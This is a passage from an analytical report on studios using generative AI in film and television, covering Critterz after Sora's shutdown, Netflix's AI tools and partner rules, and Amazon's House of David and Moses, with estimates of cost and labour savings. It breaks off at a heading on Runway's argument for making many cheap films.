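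Vertigo's founders, Richardson and Allan Niblo, also made the investors' argument in the announcement, saying that if the model worked, they could "greenlight many more great movies". Kleverov told Masters of Scale that his company had hired more people than ever, but he also expected that animation crews of 1,000 people would not return. His company's hiring is poor evidence about total employment, because a small AI company can grow while the large studios shrink.

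### The planned and actual schedules

OpenAI announced Sora's closure on March 24, 2026, seven weeks before Cannes. Kleverov had tested Sora before it had a name, but he learned of the closure at about the same time as the public. Other AI companies called that day to offer their models. Over the next two months, his team began rebuilding parts of the film and comparing models.

| Stage | Plan | Outcome |
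|---|---|---|
| Start of production | April 2025, as announced that March | In production by September 2025 |
| Cannes, May 2026 | Premiere of the finished film | Extracts shown to buyers at the film market |
| Cinema release | 2026 | Moved to the first quarter of 2027 |
| New production | None planned | Six to nine months, once a partner is in place |

The April 2025 date comes from Kidscreen's *Vertigo Films and Native Foreign unveil Critterz* (2025), which also shows that the script already existed. The nine months therefore leave out the writing and the original character designs, and perhaps some early production. If the usual three years include that work, the comparison overstates how much time *Critterz* would save. Even so, a release in March 2027 would come less than two years after the first planned start, which is quick for an animated feature.

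AGC, which is handling the film's sales, showed international buyers at Cannes footage made partly with Sora and partly with newer tools. Bloomberg Law's *AI Film ‘Critterz’ Looks for Tech Partner After OpenAI* (2026) reports that the producers spent the festival looking for a distributor and gave the first quarter of 2027 as the new release date.

By June, that date looked hard to meet. Kleverov said then that the "new official production" would start only after the film had a partner. Even if work had started on July 1, it would have finished between January and the end of March 2027, leaving almost no time to market the film. The producers do not appear to have announced a partner since. If work began in December 2026, it would finish between June and September 2027.

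Sora's closure does not fully explain the missed premiere. OpenAI closed the app and website on April 26, but it kept the API, which lets other companies' software use the model, running until September 24. Kleverov said that "we could have finished the film with Sora if we wanted to", and that he chose not to rely on a tool that would soon lose support. With seven weeks to go, a team that was nearly finished would have had a strong reason to carry on. Starting a new production suggests that much work remained, although better models and the loss of OpenAI's promotion were also reasons to switch.

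Critterz was never likely to win a prize at Cannes either. The festival bars films that use AI as their principal authoring tool from its main competition, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI is going Hollywood with ‘Critterz’*. The film might still have premiered elsewhere in the programme, and Kleverov says it could have got in.

### Why OpenAI closed Sora

Sora was expensive to run, and OpenAI had more profitable uses for the same computers. The Sora app, which let people put themselves into short videos, topped Apple's download chart after its launch in September 2025. The Wall Street Journal later found that the app grew to about a million users and then fell to about 500,000, while costing around $1 million a day, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's Sora burned a million dollars a day*. With 500,000 users, that is about $60 per user per month.

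OpenAI was also short of computing power and under pressure from Anthropic and Google. It moved capacity to coding and business products, cancelled training runs for new video models and reassigned the Sora team to simulation research for robotics. Axios' *OpenAI pivots from consumer hype to business reality* (2026) adds that OpenAI dropped plans for video in ChatGPT, and links the cuts to a possible stock market listing. Copyright disputes and worries that low-quality clips would harm the company's reputation made Sora easier to give up.

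None of these reasons has much to do with film production. A studio that saves millions of dollars on a film can pay far more for each minute of video than someone making a joke clip for friends. Other companies, including Google and ByteDance, kept improving their video models. Sora's closure suggests that a mass-market video app was a poor use of scarce chips in early 2026, but it is only weak evidence about the economics of AI in film-making.

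### The agreement with Disney

On December 11, 2025, Disney (2025) announced a much larger deal with OpenAI. A three-year licence would let Sora users generate short videos with more than 200 characters from Disney, Marvel, Pixar and *Star Wars*, and Disney+ would stream a selection of them. The licence excluded the characters' voices and the likenesses of real actors. Disney also planned to invest $1 billion in OpenAI and to use its software internally.

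The two companies never completed the agreement, which needed further negotiation and board approval. It ended when OpenAI shut down Sora, and no money changed hands, according to Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026). Disney reportedly learned of the closure less than an hour before the public did. Michael Traube, a lawyer quoted in Hughes Hubbard's *Michael Traube discusses industry implications after OpenAI's Sora shutdown*, said OpenAI had no obligation to warn Disney.

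The agreement mainly covered fan videos, so its collapse did not deprive Disney's film-makers of a production tool, and some of them were probably relieved. TheWrap's *RIP Sora* describes unease among creators whose characters would have appeared in other people's clips without their consent, and fears inside Disney that the agreement would deter talented directors from working there.

Disney continued to pursue generative AI. In November 2026 it announced a partnership with Adobe to develop models tailored to its own properties (Manfredi, 2026, *Disney, Adobe Launch Strategic Partnership to Advance AI-Powered Storytelling*). These models are closer to production work than Sora's fan videos were, but Disney will again depend partly on an outside company.

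### The risk of relying on a vendor's model

Sora ran only on OpenAI's computers, so film-makers could not keep a copy for the length of a production, as they can with a version of Blender. When a vendor withdraws a model, the team keeps its finished shots but can no longer revise them with the tool that made them. A replacement model may draw fur, light and movement differently, so new shots may not match old ones. The team must then correct the differences by hand, accept them or generate the old shots again.

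OpenAI gave little warning that it would close Sora. TechInformed notes that the company added longer videos and higher resolution to Sora's API on March 12 and a new editor to the app on March 19. Five days later, it announced the closure. It gave API users six months' notice, which was generous by the standards of consumer software but shorter than even the nine-month schedule for *Critterz*. Few animated features could be made in six months.

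The exclusive arrangement made matters worse, because the production had no second model already in use. But the team can take the hand-drawn designs, the script and any recorded voices to another vendor, because they do not depend on Sora. A film loses less when a model disappears if people have settled more of its design before generation begins.

Kleverov does not want to build his own tools, since well-funded companies already make them. For commercials, he keeps to one set of tools for the two or three months the job takes. A feature needs a longer commitment, which a producer could get from a contract that keeps the model available until delivery, or from a model the studio can run on its own machines. Any estimate of what AI saves should include the cost of either option. An investor or insurer will also want to know what happens if the vendor changes its plans.

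### What remains untested

*Critterz* was supposed to test whether a small team could make a feature of cinema quality at this price, and whether families would pay to see it. With the film delayed, both questions remain open. Kleverov says potential partners at Cannes told him they forgot they were watching AI, but they had seen only extracts, and he was trying to interest them in the film. Its final cost could rise because the team has to redo work, or fall because newer models need fewer attempts. Even if the second production takes nine months, it will not be a fair test of the original schedule, because the team will have started with designs and experience from the first.

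A crew of similar size has since made *Gods Don't Give Gifts*, a feature from the AI company Fable Studios that opened in a Los Angeles cinema on December 4, 2026. About 31 people worked on it, and AI generated every image, according to Inquisitr's *AI film 'Gods Don't Give Gifts' opens in Los Angeles theater* (2026). The film shows that around 30 people can finish a feature with these tools, but it is a set of science fiction vignettes, which is probably easier to make than a family adventure that has to keep the same characters consistent throughout.

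## Netflix: from one scene in El Eternauta to its own AI tools

Netflix used generative AI to show a building collapsing in *El Eternauta*, a six-episode Argentine science fiction series about the survivors of a toxic snowfall in Buenos Aires, released on April 30, 2025. That July, co-chief executive Ted Sarandos told investors that the collapse was the first finished footage from generative AI in any Netflix original, according to Brand Innovators' *Netflix’s CEO embraces GenAI as creative tool*. Amazon's *House of David*, released earlier that year, also contained generated shots.

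Eyeline, an effects company that Netflix owns, worked on the sequence with the show's creative team. With conventional software, artists would have modelled the building in 3D and simulated its debris and dust. A video model removes most of that work, but people still have to design the shot, choose among versions and match the best one to the surrounding footage. Netflix does not appear to have published which steps Eyeline's artists did by hand.

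Entrepreneur's *Netflix Co-CEO Says the Company Used AI on a TV Show* reports Sarandos's claim that Eyeline finished the sequence ten times faster than it could have with standard tools and workflows. Nobody made the sequence both ways, so he was comparing a real schedule with an estimate. The labour saved also depends on how many people worked on the sequence. If ten artists would have needed ten weeks and the same ten finished in one, labour fell by 90%. If Eyeline used 30 artists for that week, labour fell by 70%.

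Netflix does not appear to have since documented the comparison with figures for hours, crew size or cost. A tenfold gain on one shot of falling masonry is quite believable, because debris and dust are slow to simulate and viewers do not know exactly how they should look. But the figure comes from an executive speaking on an earnings call about a supplier his company owns.

Sarandos also said that the show could not have afforded the sequence by conventional means. If so, using AI took no work from anyone and created work for Eyeline's artists. It also saved no money, since the alternative was a cheaper scene without the collapse. This fits Sarandos's usual case for AI, which puts quality ahead of savings. When James Cameron called for halving the cost of effects-heavy films, Sarandos replied that making films 10% better was an even bigger opportunity. On the July call, according to TVBEurope,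 he described AI as a way to make films and series "better, not just cheaper".

### From one shot to a whole season

Suppose a season takes 100 person-years of work, and sequences like the collapse account for 2% of it. Doing that work ten times faster would cut it from 2 person-years to 0.2, reducing the season's total by 1.8%. Even a tool that did the work instantly would save only 2%.

In general, if a share f of the work becomes k times faster, total labour falls by f × (1 − 1/k). With a tenfold gain, the results are:

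| Share of the work affected | Fall in total labour | Break-even output |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.8% | 1.02 times |
| 10% | 9% | 1.10 times |
| 30% | 27% | 1.37 times |
| 56% | 50% | 2 times |

A tenfold speedup from the tools would halve a production's labour only if it applied to more than half of the work. Post-production accounts for only 7% to 13% of a film's budget by Follows' count, so a tenfold speedup in every post-production job would save about 6% to 12% of the total.

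A 1.8% saving threatens few jobs across the season. It also pays for very little new work, because Netflix would need the savings from about 55 such seasons to staff one more.

The effects department would see a much bigger change. If effects account for 10 of the season's 100 person-years, and 2 of those 10 fall to 0.2, the department loses 18% of its work. A producer who expects AI to make little difference to the budget and an artist who expects it to reduce the work available could therefore both be right.

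### The rules for production partners

In August 2025, a month after the disclosure, Netflix published guidance for the companies that make its programmes. They have to tell their contact at Netflix about any planned use of generative AI. For low-risk uses, telling the contact may be enough. A use counts as low-risk if it meets five conditions:

1. The output does not copy identifiable features of material that the production does not own.
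2. The tool does not store the production's material, reuse it or train on it.
3. The tool runs in a secure business environment where possible.
4. The output is temporary and will not appear in the finished programme.
5. The tool does not replace performances or create new ones, or do work that a union contract covers, without consent.

Mood boards and reference images usually pass. If a use fails any condition, or the producer is unsure, it has to go to Netflix first and may need written approval. Under the fourth condition, that includes practically every generated image meant for the screen, although the guidance allows some judgement over incidental background items such as a poster on a wall. Main characters and settings central to the story always need approval, as do tools trained on art or faces that the production has no rights to.

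The rules are strictest about performers. A producer needs an actor's documented consent to make a digital replica, a computer-made copy of the actor's voice or likeness. Producers must also refer to Netflix any changes that affect the emotional tone or intent of a performance. Greg Peters, the other co-chief executive, has since told a French television programme that Netflix does not believe in virtual actors.

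Most effects artists get much less protection from these rules. The fifth condition covers work under a union contract, which few of them have. Effects staff at Marvel and Disney voted to join IATSE only in 2023, and much of the industry's effects work goes to companies abroad. The guidance does not limit how many artists a production may replace with approved tools. Its main purpose seems to be to protect Netflix from lawsuits, leaks and arguments with actors, which is reasonable for a distributor but does little for effects artists.

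### InterPositive and Ben Affleck's argument

On March 5, 2026, Netflix announced that it was buying InterPositive, an AI company that the actor and director Ben Affleck founded in 2022. Netflix did not disclose the price. Bloomberg's *Netflix to Pay as Much as $600 Million* (2026) cites people familiar with the deal, who said that Netflix paid a smaller sum in cash and would pay the owners more, up to $600 million in total, if the company met performance targets. Bloomberg's *Netflix Acquires Ben Affleck-Founded AI Moviemaking Business* (2026) reports that InterPositive employed about a dozen people, so the maximum price is about $50 million per employee.

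The tools use a model trained on a production's dailies, the raw footage that a crew shoots each day. The model learns how that production's sets, actors and lighting look. It can then replace a missing shot, correct lighting or improve a background, as TheWrap's *Netflix Acquires Ben Affleck’s AI Production Startup* explains. The tools also adjust colour, reframe shots and remove stunt wires. One production's dailies are far too little footage to train a video model from scratch, so the tools presumably adapt a model already trained on other footage.

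This approach avoids some of the problems that held up *Critterz*. The new images only have to match existing footage, and Netflix now owns the software, so no outside vendor can withdraw it during a production.

Affleck distinguishes his tools from software that generates scenes from a written prompt. The difference matters to a director, who still shoots the film. It matters less to an effects artist, because a program that supplies a missing shot generates images with or without a prompt.

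Before the sale, at a CNBC investor conference in November 2024, Affleck said that AI could write verse that sounds Elizabethan but could not write Shakespeare. He thought that such systems recombine what already exists and lack the taste to know when a piece of work is finished. He expected them to take over the laborious and costly parts of film-making, which would lower costs and let more people make films like *Good Will Hunting*. In the announcement of the sale, he likewise said that his own tools remove the "logistical, difficult, technical stuff that often gets in the way", as Michigan Public's *Netflix acquires Ben Affleck's AI company* (2026) quotes him.

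Creative and laborious work are harder to separate than this suggests. Removing a wire is drudgery, but lighting is one of a cinematographer's main contributions, and software that relights a shot afterwards moves some of those decisions to someone else. Affleck is a writer, director and actor, and his argument gives those jobs much more protection than any others on a film. In 2024 he said of the visual effects business, "They're in trouble." He had founded InterPositive in 2022, so he already had a financial interest in being right.

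InterPositive's tools could save more than the tenfold speed-up in *El Eternauta* did, even if they speed up each task far less. Nearly every shot needs its colour adjusted and many need repair, while few need a collapsing building. Doubling the speed of 20% of the work saves 10% of the total, more than five times the saving in the earlier example. The largest savings may come outside post-production. If an editor can generate a missing shot, the producer does not have to bring back the actors and crew to film it, and the crew loses those paid days.

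Even at $600 million, Netflix could recover the price over five years by saving $120 million a year, or about 0.6% of what it spends on content, which is far below Cameron's 50%. In July, Sarandos said that the results were still "early days".

### Three hundred titles

Netflix's *Q2 26 Shareholder Letter* (2026), from July 16, reports that the company's partners had used generative AI in roughly 300 titles so far that year, with the largest share of the work in post-production. Netflix had previously mentioned only individual examples, such as making characters look younger in *Happy Gilmore 2* and planning costumes and sets for *Billionaires' Bunker* (Invezz, 2025).

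The letter names three productions in which AI helped create complex sequences: *Glory* from India, *Brasil 70: A Saga do Tri* from Brazil and the American documentary series *The American Experiment*. The tools enlarged crowds, staged historical battles and produced establishing shots. Netflix says some productions would otherwise have had to leave out key shots.

The count of around 300 titles shows that the technology has moved well past a trial, but it is a poor measure of how much labour AI has replaced. A series counts once whether AI produced its battle scenes or only a storyboard. Film Stories' *Netflix has used generative AI in around 300 of its films* (2026) notes that post-production could mean anything from editing to colour grading to effects. The letter also doesn't say how many titles Netflix made in the same period, so the share that used generative AI can't be calculated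 from it.

Sarandos gave a more specific figure for *The American Experiment*, a five-episode series. It includes 17 minutes of AI-enhanced footage that its makers produced "twice as fast and at half the cost", according to *Netflix used AI to produce 17 minutes of a documentary* (Gerut, 2026). That speedup is much smaller than the tenfold one reported for the building collapse in *El Eternauta*, but it applies to much more footage.

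The saving on the whole series depends on how much those minutes would have cost by conventional means. Suppose the five episodes run for 250 minutes. If every minute would have cost the same, the AI footage would have made up 7% of the budget, and halving its cost saved about 3%. But battles cost more than interviews. If the 17 minutes would have cost five times as much per minute as the rest, they would have made up 27% of the budget, and the saving was about 13%. Both results assume that Netflix would have paid for the full conventional version. Its own remark about leaving out key shots makes that doubtful.

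### Effects workers' replies

Sarandos describes Netflix's use of AI as "real people doing real work with better tools". Many effects artists would accept that the tools are useful, but their main complaint is how the industry pays for the work. Effects companies usually bid a fixed price for a set of shots and hire many of their artists for one project at a time. An artist who finishes in half the time reaches the end of the contract sooner. The studio then knows about the faster method and expects a lower bid on the next project, so it gets much of the gain.

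Beginners have a further worry, because many artists get into the business by removing wires, tracing around actors and cleaning up backgrounds. Tools like InterPositive's are best at these dull jobs. An effects company can stop hiring juniors while keeping all its senior artists, and the loss would not show up as layoffs.

Artists also doubt that generating a first version quickly means the shot will be finished quickly. In a conventional effects shot, the building, dust and light are separate elements, so an artist can thin out the dust without touching the rest. A generated clip is a single image sequence, so a new version may change things the director liked. This objection has weakened as the tools have improved, and it applies less to software that edits existing footage than to software that generates a scene from scratch.

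Some in the industry are more hopeful. Davier Yoon, a co-founder of the Singapore animation studio CraveFX, told the BBC after the *El Eternauta* announcement that AI would let smaller studios produce expensive-looking effects, and that the artist still decides what goes into the final image. His company could win work by using AI, so his position differs from that of an artist on a short contract.

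Faster tools could improve effects artists' jobs without removing paid work. In a 2023 IATSE survey, 70% of effects workers said they had worked unpaid overtime. If AI cuts those hours first, artists would go home earlier and earn the same. But they would need enough bargaining power to stop employers from accepting more shots or hiring fewer people instead.

### Spending, output and jobs

Netflix has disclosed more about its spending than about anything else relevant to the investors' argument. It spent $16.2 billion on content in 2024 and $17.1 billion in 2025, and it could spend up to $20 billion in 2026, according to Gerut. On the July earnings call, Sarandos forecast that content expense would rise by about 10% this year, after averaging 8% growth over the last five years and 14% over the last ten (AllMind AI's *Q2 2026 Netflix Inc Earnings Call* (2026)). Content expense spreads the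 cost of each title over time, so it can grow more slowly than spending.

Sarandos also said that Netflix increases its content spending more slowly than its revenue. That suggests it sets its budget by what it earns, so a cheaper series would leave room for another one. Gerut quotes him as saying that savings from AI "will likely be reinvested into more content". The investors' argument depends on studios using savings this way, and Netflix has come closer to promising it than most, though "likely" is not a commitment. In the same quarter, Netflix spent a record $4.7 billion buying back its own shares, helped by a $2.8 billion fee it received when its planned merger with Warner Bros. Discovery fell through.

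A growing budget can offset some loss of labour. If labour is half the cost of a series and Netflix's total budget grows by 10%, AI could cut labour per series by 17% without reducing total work, because each series would cost about 8% less and Netflix could make 20% more of them. A larger cut would reduce total work. Nothing Netflix has disclosed suggests that its labour savings have reached 17% across all its titles, so on these assumptions its spending could be supporting more work than before.

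But not all of the extra money goes on films and series. Live events take about 5% of the budget, or around $1 billion, and need few effects artists or screenwriters. Higher wages and star salaries also take part of any increase. Viewing has grown much more slowly than spending, with total hours up by 2% in the first half of 2026. Stout (2026), in *Netflix content shake-up and Q3 2026 results*, cites an estimate by the investment bank Jefferies that the average member now watches about 49 hours a month, down from 66 in early 2023. Netflix replies that some hours are worth more than others, and its revenue has grown faster than its spending. Still, these figures do not suggest that members want many more programmes.

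By October, investors were more concerned about growth than about AI. Netflix reported a third-quarter profit of $3.66 billion, up 44% from a year earlier, but its shares fell because it expected revenue to grow more slowly (Manfredi, 2026, *Netflix Warns of Disappointing Q4 Revenue As Growth Questions Remain*). The week before, it had announced plans to cut nearly 1,000 jobs, about 6% of its workforce, as part of "organizational changes" (Ortutay and Chapman, 2026, *Netflix posts higher Q3 profit but revenue growth worries pull shares lower*). Netflix did not attribute the cuts to AI or say how many were effects jobs.

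Netflix had about 16,000 full-time employees at the end of 2025, but most of the people who make its programmes work for production companies and outside effects suppliers. If AI halved the effects labour on every Netflix title, most of the lost jobs would be at those companies and would not appear in Netflix's headcount.

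## Amazon: House of David and the promise of five films for the price of one

Amazon makes a bolder promise about output than Netflix does. Albert Cheng, who leads AI work at Amazon MGM Studios, the company's film and television arm, says the studio can make five films for what it usually spends on one. Amazon's best-known use of AI-generated footage is in *House of David*, a series about the biblical king from the production company Wonder Project. Jon Erwin, the film-maker behind *Young Washington*, created the series.

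### From 73 generated shots to almost 400

The first season, released in early 2025, used generative AI in 73 of its 850 effects shots, according to UBC Allard School of Law's *Amazon Prime Video uses AI to bring epic scenes to life*. The second, released that October, used it in 350 to 400 shots, according to TheWrap's *‘House of David’ Showrunner Defends Using 5x More AI*.

Erwin wanted battles and landscapes that his budget could not pay for. The team made them in roughly this order:

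1. The crew films the actors on location, in front of a green screen or in front of a wall of LED screens.
2. Artists use an image generator to design the setting, the weather or the army.
3. A video model turns those images into moving footage.
4. Other software raises the resolution of the footage to broadcast quality.
5. Artists combine it with the filmed actors in conventional effects programs.

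Erwin compares this to puppetry. The actor, filmed by a real camera, is the hand inside the puppet, and the digital world around the actor is the puppet.

For the first season, the team used Midjourney, Magnific, Topaz, Runway and Kling alongside conventional programs such as Nuke and After Effects, according to mxdwn. By the end of the second, it relied on 10 to 15 core tools. Because the series already used several vendors' models, it was less exposed to losing any one of them than *Critterz* was to the closure of Sora.

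The sixth episode of the first season tells the origin story of the giant Goliath, with digital characters, rain, smoke and feathered angels' wings. In an interview on Runway's website, Erwin said his team finished the sequence in a couple of weeks and a traditional process would have taken four or five months. That is about ten times faster, similar to Netflix's figure for *El Eternauta*, and the estimate has the same weakness. In this case, Runway published it and sells the software. Erwin does not appear to have said how many artists worked on the sequence, so the saving in labour is unknown.

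### What an episode cost

Jeff Thomas, who directed two episodes of the second season, said each episode cost less than $5 million, while studios generally thought such a series needed $12 million to $15 million. The Miami Herald's *Why 'House of David' director thinks AI can save Hollywood jobs* reports both figures and notes that Erwin declined to disclose any budgets.

If Thomas is right, the series cost at least 58% to 67% less than expected. Faster effects work can't explain most of that saving. Even eliminating the cost of effects would save that much only if they made up more than half of the conventional budget, which is several times post-production's usual share. An effects-heavy series spends more than usual on post-production, but the producers must also have saved on sets, extras and travel, or the original estimate was too high.

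A $15 million episode was never likely either. When Erwin pitched the series, executives told him to think of something smaller. The realistic alternative was a cheaper *House of David* with smaller battles, or no series at all.

### *Moses* in a week

Erwin's next series for Amazon relied on the tools much more heavily. *The Old Stories: Moses*, a three-part prequel starring Ben Kingsley, came out in May 2026. Erwin wrote the script that January and made a four-minute trailer entirely with AI. Amazon approved the series before the end of the month. He then filmed the whole series in one week on a soundstage in Culver City, with a crew of 100.

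Erwin made 18 versions of the parting of the Red Sea from written prompts and generated the water in less than an hour. The crew showed a tidal wave on an LED wall surrounding the set so Kingsley could react to it. For an Egyptian palace, they built columns out of cardboard boxes and used AI to cover them with carvings. The set had room for only 20 extras, and AI supplied hundreds more. Erwin also used AI to make Kingsley look younger, but he did not let it generate the performance.

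A crew of 100 working for a week puts in about two person-years. The Miami Herald says a conventional shoot would have taken months. If the same crew had worked for three months, it would have put in 25 person-years, so Amazon would need to make about 13 series like *Moses* to provide as much work on set. This comparison leaves out writing, preparation and post-production, where the saving may have been smaller.

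When asked about the extras that AI had displaced, Erwin rejected the comparison because *Moses* "would have never been made otherwise". If he is right, even one week's work for 100 people is a gain. But a studio with a fixed budget would have spent the money on something else. A modest drama with a six-week shoot, for example, would have given a crew of the same size five more weeks of work than *Moses* did.

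Erwin also argues that AI can bring back production work that has moved abroad. There is some evidence for this, since the second season of *House of David* moved part of its filming from Greece to Los Angeles. That helps Californian crews at the expense of Greek ones, without adding jobs overall. Much of the slow work of tracing around actors, which AI now speeds up, had gone to India and other lower-wage countries, so the artists who lose it may not appear in American job figures.

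Erwin stands to gain from persuading other studios, because Innovative Dream, the production services company he launched in April 2026 with Amazon's backing, plans to rent its facilities to them.

### Cheng's AI studio

Cheng joined Amazon in 2015 and used to run Prime Video, its streaming service (CAPE's *Albert Cheng*). His AI Studio develops tools to cut costs and speed up production. In early 2026, according to The Independent, it was still a "two pizza team" (Jeff Bezos's term for a group that two pizzas can feed), made up mostly of engineers and scientists. The tools are supposed to keep characters consistent from shot to shot and to work with the software that film-makers already use. The Decoder's *Amazon launches AI Studio to cut film and TV production costs* names Robert Stromberg, the director of *Maleficent*, and the animator Colin Brady among the early testers.

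Amazon planned a closed test with industry partners in March 2026 and expected results by May. Cheng discussed the test that month at AI on the Lot, a conference in Los Angeles, but Amazon does not appear to have published any costs, hours or crew sizes from it.

At the conference, Amazon announced a production platform, Project Nara, and a fund for film-makers who use it. Creative Tech Orbit's *Amazon Exec Advocates for “AI Assisted” Tax Incentives, Reveals Greenlit Projects* explains that Amazon trained the platform on properties it already owns. The platform also records what people contribute, which helps Amazon claim copyright in the result. The fund's first projects were three animated children's series: *Cupcake & Friends*, *Love, Diana Music Hunters* and *Punky Duck*. Each team had five weeks to make a pilot, according to The Decoder, and Amazon did not disclose the size of the grants.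 Five weeks is very quick for an animated pilot, but without the budget or the number of artists, it is impossible to tell how much labour the tools saved.

Cheng also told Axios that he expects AI to let more individuals "be their own content studio" (*Hollywood reframes AI as infrastructure, not replacement*). He may well be right about the wider market, since anyone can already rent a video model and publish the results online. But Amazon's choices are little evidence for this. Only Amazon MGM and the creators it selects can use Project Nara (TV Technology's *Amazon MGM Studios, AWS Launch the GenAI Creators’ Fund*), and the three series came from BuzzFeed's studio, an executive at an established children's media company and an Emmy-winning animator.

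In August 2026, Prime Video also released *Castle Walls*, an AI-generated historical drama from Turkey. TodoTV News (2026) reports that it has two 15-minute episodes, written by television veterans and made by the AI subsidiary of Ay Yapım, one of Turkey's leading production companies. It is a good example of AI-made television reaching a worldwide audience, but its makers were not newcomers to the industry.

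### Testing the five-for-one claim

Cheng told Axios that "we can actually fit five movies into what we would typically spend on one". That requires an 80% cut in the cost of each film, and he did not name a film that had achieved it. The figures from *House of David*, and a general estimate that Erwin gave the Miami Herald, are less ambitious:

| Speaker | Cost compared with a conventional production | Productions for the price of one |
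|---|---|---|
| Thomas, on *House of David* | under 33% to 42% | more than 2.4 to 3 |
| Erwin, on his methods in general | under 30% | more than 3.3 |
| Cheng, on films | 20% | 5 |

Suppose that Cheng is right, and that Amazon spends all of the savings on more films. Total payroll is total spending multiplied by labour's share of it. If spending stays the same, payroll stays the same only if labour's share does too. The figures below are invented to show what happens when the share falls:

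| | One conventional film | Five films made with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of each film | $100 million | $20 million |
| Total spending | $100 million | $100 million |
| Labour's share of spending | 60% | 40% |
| Payroll for each film | $60 million | $8 million |
| Total payroll | $60 million | $40 million |

The studio makes five times as many films but pays a third less in total wages. To get payroll back to $60 million, it would have to make seven and a half of the cheaper films and spend $150 million.

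Labour's share could rise if the tools mainly replace travel, location fees and building materials. At 70%, wages on the five films would total $70 million. *Moses* used cardboard columns and needed no travel, but it also saved on labour, with few extras and a very short shoot. If software takes over work that people used to do, part of the payroll goes to computing instead. Project Nara runs on Amazon's own cloud service, so when a production uses it, some of that money stays within Amazon.

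A smaller payroll also need not mean less work for the crew, because films pay people very unequally. Suppose that stars and other top earners take $20 million of the conventional film's payroll but only $2 million on each of the five cheaper films. The rest of the cast and crew would then earn $30 million in total instead of $40 million, a fall of a quarter, while the whole payroll would fall by a third.

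### How many films Amazon makes

Cheng says that Amazon reinvests the time and money it saves in more content. The company's own figures show that its spending has risen much more than the number of films it releases. Amazon (2026) expects to have released 133 films between 2022 and 2026, compared with the 122 that Amazon and MGM released in total in the five years before Amazon bought MGM.

| | 2017–2021 | 2022–2026 | Change |
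|---|---|---|---|
| Films | 122 | 133 | up 9% |
| Production spending | $2.6 billion | $5.22 billion | up 101% |
| Average per film | $21 million | $39 million | up 84% |

Amazon published these figures to show that the merger had been good for the industry. It describes the production costs as money paid to everyone who worked on the films, but some of that money must have gone to equipment, locations and materials. Inflation also accounts for part of the increase, and the pandemic and the 2023 strikes disrupted both periods. Even so, payroll very probably rose a great deal.

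But it rose because Amazon spent far more on each film, which is the opposite of what the investors describe. Most of the 133 films were finished or well under way before Cheng's group had any tools to offer, so the figures can't be used to judge its methods. They do show that Amazon used extra film money mainly to make more expensive films. At a fifth of the average cost, the same $5.22 billion would have paid for 665 films, or more than two a week for five years.

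The AI projects have added a little to Amazon's output. Barmack (2026) reports in *Amazon Has TV's First Fully AI-Made Series. There's No Going Back* that, besides *Moses*, *Castle Walls* and the children's series, Amazon has acquired an AI-generated film based on the Turkish crime series *Çukur*. None of these is a conventional studio film made for a fifth of the usual price, which is what it would take to support Cheng's claim.

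### Layoffs at Amazon

Amazon cut 14,000 jobs across the company in October 2025 and about 16,000 more in January 2026, a week before news of Cheng's plans came out. Together, the cuts came to almost 10% of its corporate workforce, according to Chain Store Age. Amazon did not break down the January cuts by department, though Reuters had reported beforehand that Prime Video would be among those affected. Those laid off in October included Donna Rosenstein, the head of casting for series, who had built up the studio's casting department over ten years (TheWrap's *Veteran Casting Exec Donna Rosenstein Among Amazon MGM Studios Layoffs*).

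Amazon's stated reason for the layoffs in January was "reducing layers, increasing ownership, and removing bureaucracy", according to an internal memo quoted in SiliconANGLE's *Amazon lays off 16,000 employees to prioritize growth areas* (2026). The studio had also cut staff before it had an AI group. In January 2024, it eliminated several hundred jobs at Prime Video and Amazon MGM because, Adweek reports, management wanted to move money to the areas where it had the most impact.

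These cuts are therefore weak evidence that AI is replacing film workers. As at Netflix, they fell on permanent staff, who include few crew members or effects artists. The cuts are also hard to reconcile with a plan to make many more films, since somebody has to choose, cast and release them.

### What film-makers and artists say

The film-maker Justine Bateman, quoted by TheWrap, objects that AI would make sense if the industry were short of writers, directors, actors or location managers. "We have more workers than we have jobs", she said, so the only problem it solves is a chief executive's wish for wider profit margins. Erwin responds that there are too few jobs because production costs so much. "There's no green lights, there's no jobs", he said in an interview quoted by Chattaway. He has a point about projects like his own, which studios had thought too expensive. His argument is less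 convincing for Amazon, which nearly doubled its average spending per film.

Animators objected to the children's series. Cartoon Brew's *Amazon Unveils Its First GenAI Animation Projects* describes artists and unions as wary of losing work and of tools trained on copyrighted material. It calls the involvement of Jorge Gutierrez, the creator of *Punky Duck*, surprising because he had long spoken up for artists. Gutierrez, who had wanted to show artists "driving this new tech", withdrew within days, apologised to those he had upset and said he would not make the series. His withdrawal suggests that a studio may struggle to recruit well-known artists for AI projects even when it offers them money and creative control.

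Cheng wants public money to support smaller crews. At the May conference, he said AI could bring production back to Los Angeles and urged the audience to campaign for "AI assisted tax incentives", because the existing ones favour large productions. California counts qualified wages towards its tax credit, so a production that replaces some of its crew with software can claim for less pay. A credit designed for smaller crews would remove that disadvantage, but the state would then get fewer jobs for each dollar spent on production.

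## Runway and Lionsgate: many cheap films instead of one expensive one

In April 2026, Cristóbal Valenzuela, a co-founder and co-chief executive of the video-model company Runway, argued that a studio about to spend $100 million on one film should make 50 with the money, because more films would mean more chances of a hit. That is ten times as many as the five films Amazon promised for the price of one.

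This version of the investors' argument is the most favourable to jobs, because the studio spends as much as before. If half of every budget goes on wages, the studio pays $50 million in wages whether it makes 50 films at $2 million each or one at $100 million. Each cheaper film uses 98% less labour, so the studio breaks even on total labour by making 50 times as many. Fifty films also need 50 scripts and, usually, 50 directors.

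The screenwriter Van Robichaux made a looser version of this argument on a 2025 panel. In TheWrap's *AI in Hollywood*, he concedes that AI may mean fewer people on each project but thinks more projects could make up for it. With Valenzuela's numbers, they would, if the studio earns enough from the 50 films to make another 50 the next year.

### What Runway stands to gain

Valenzuela sells the tools that the 50 films would use, and 50 features need far more generated footage than one. He has argued since at least 2023 that such tools make storytelling more accessible, including in Semafor's *Runway CEO*.

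Runway raised $315 million in February 2026. *New Funding to Scale World Simulation* (Valenzuela, 2026) names General Atlantic as the lead investor and lists Nvidia, AMD Ventures, Adobe Ventures, Fidelity and others as participants. Nvidia and AMD make chips for AI, so if studios generate more video, they gain both as investors and as chipmakers. The round valued Runway at $5.3 billion, according to Bloomberg's *AI Video Startup Runway Valued at $5.3 Billion With New Funding* (2026).

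Film is only part of Runway's business. The investment research site Sacra estimates that Runway's annualised revenue reached $200 million in August 2026, up from $96 million at the end of 2025, and that the growth comes increasingly from companies making marketing material. Runway could therefore do well even if no studio took Valenzuela's advice.

### The chance of a hit

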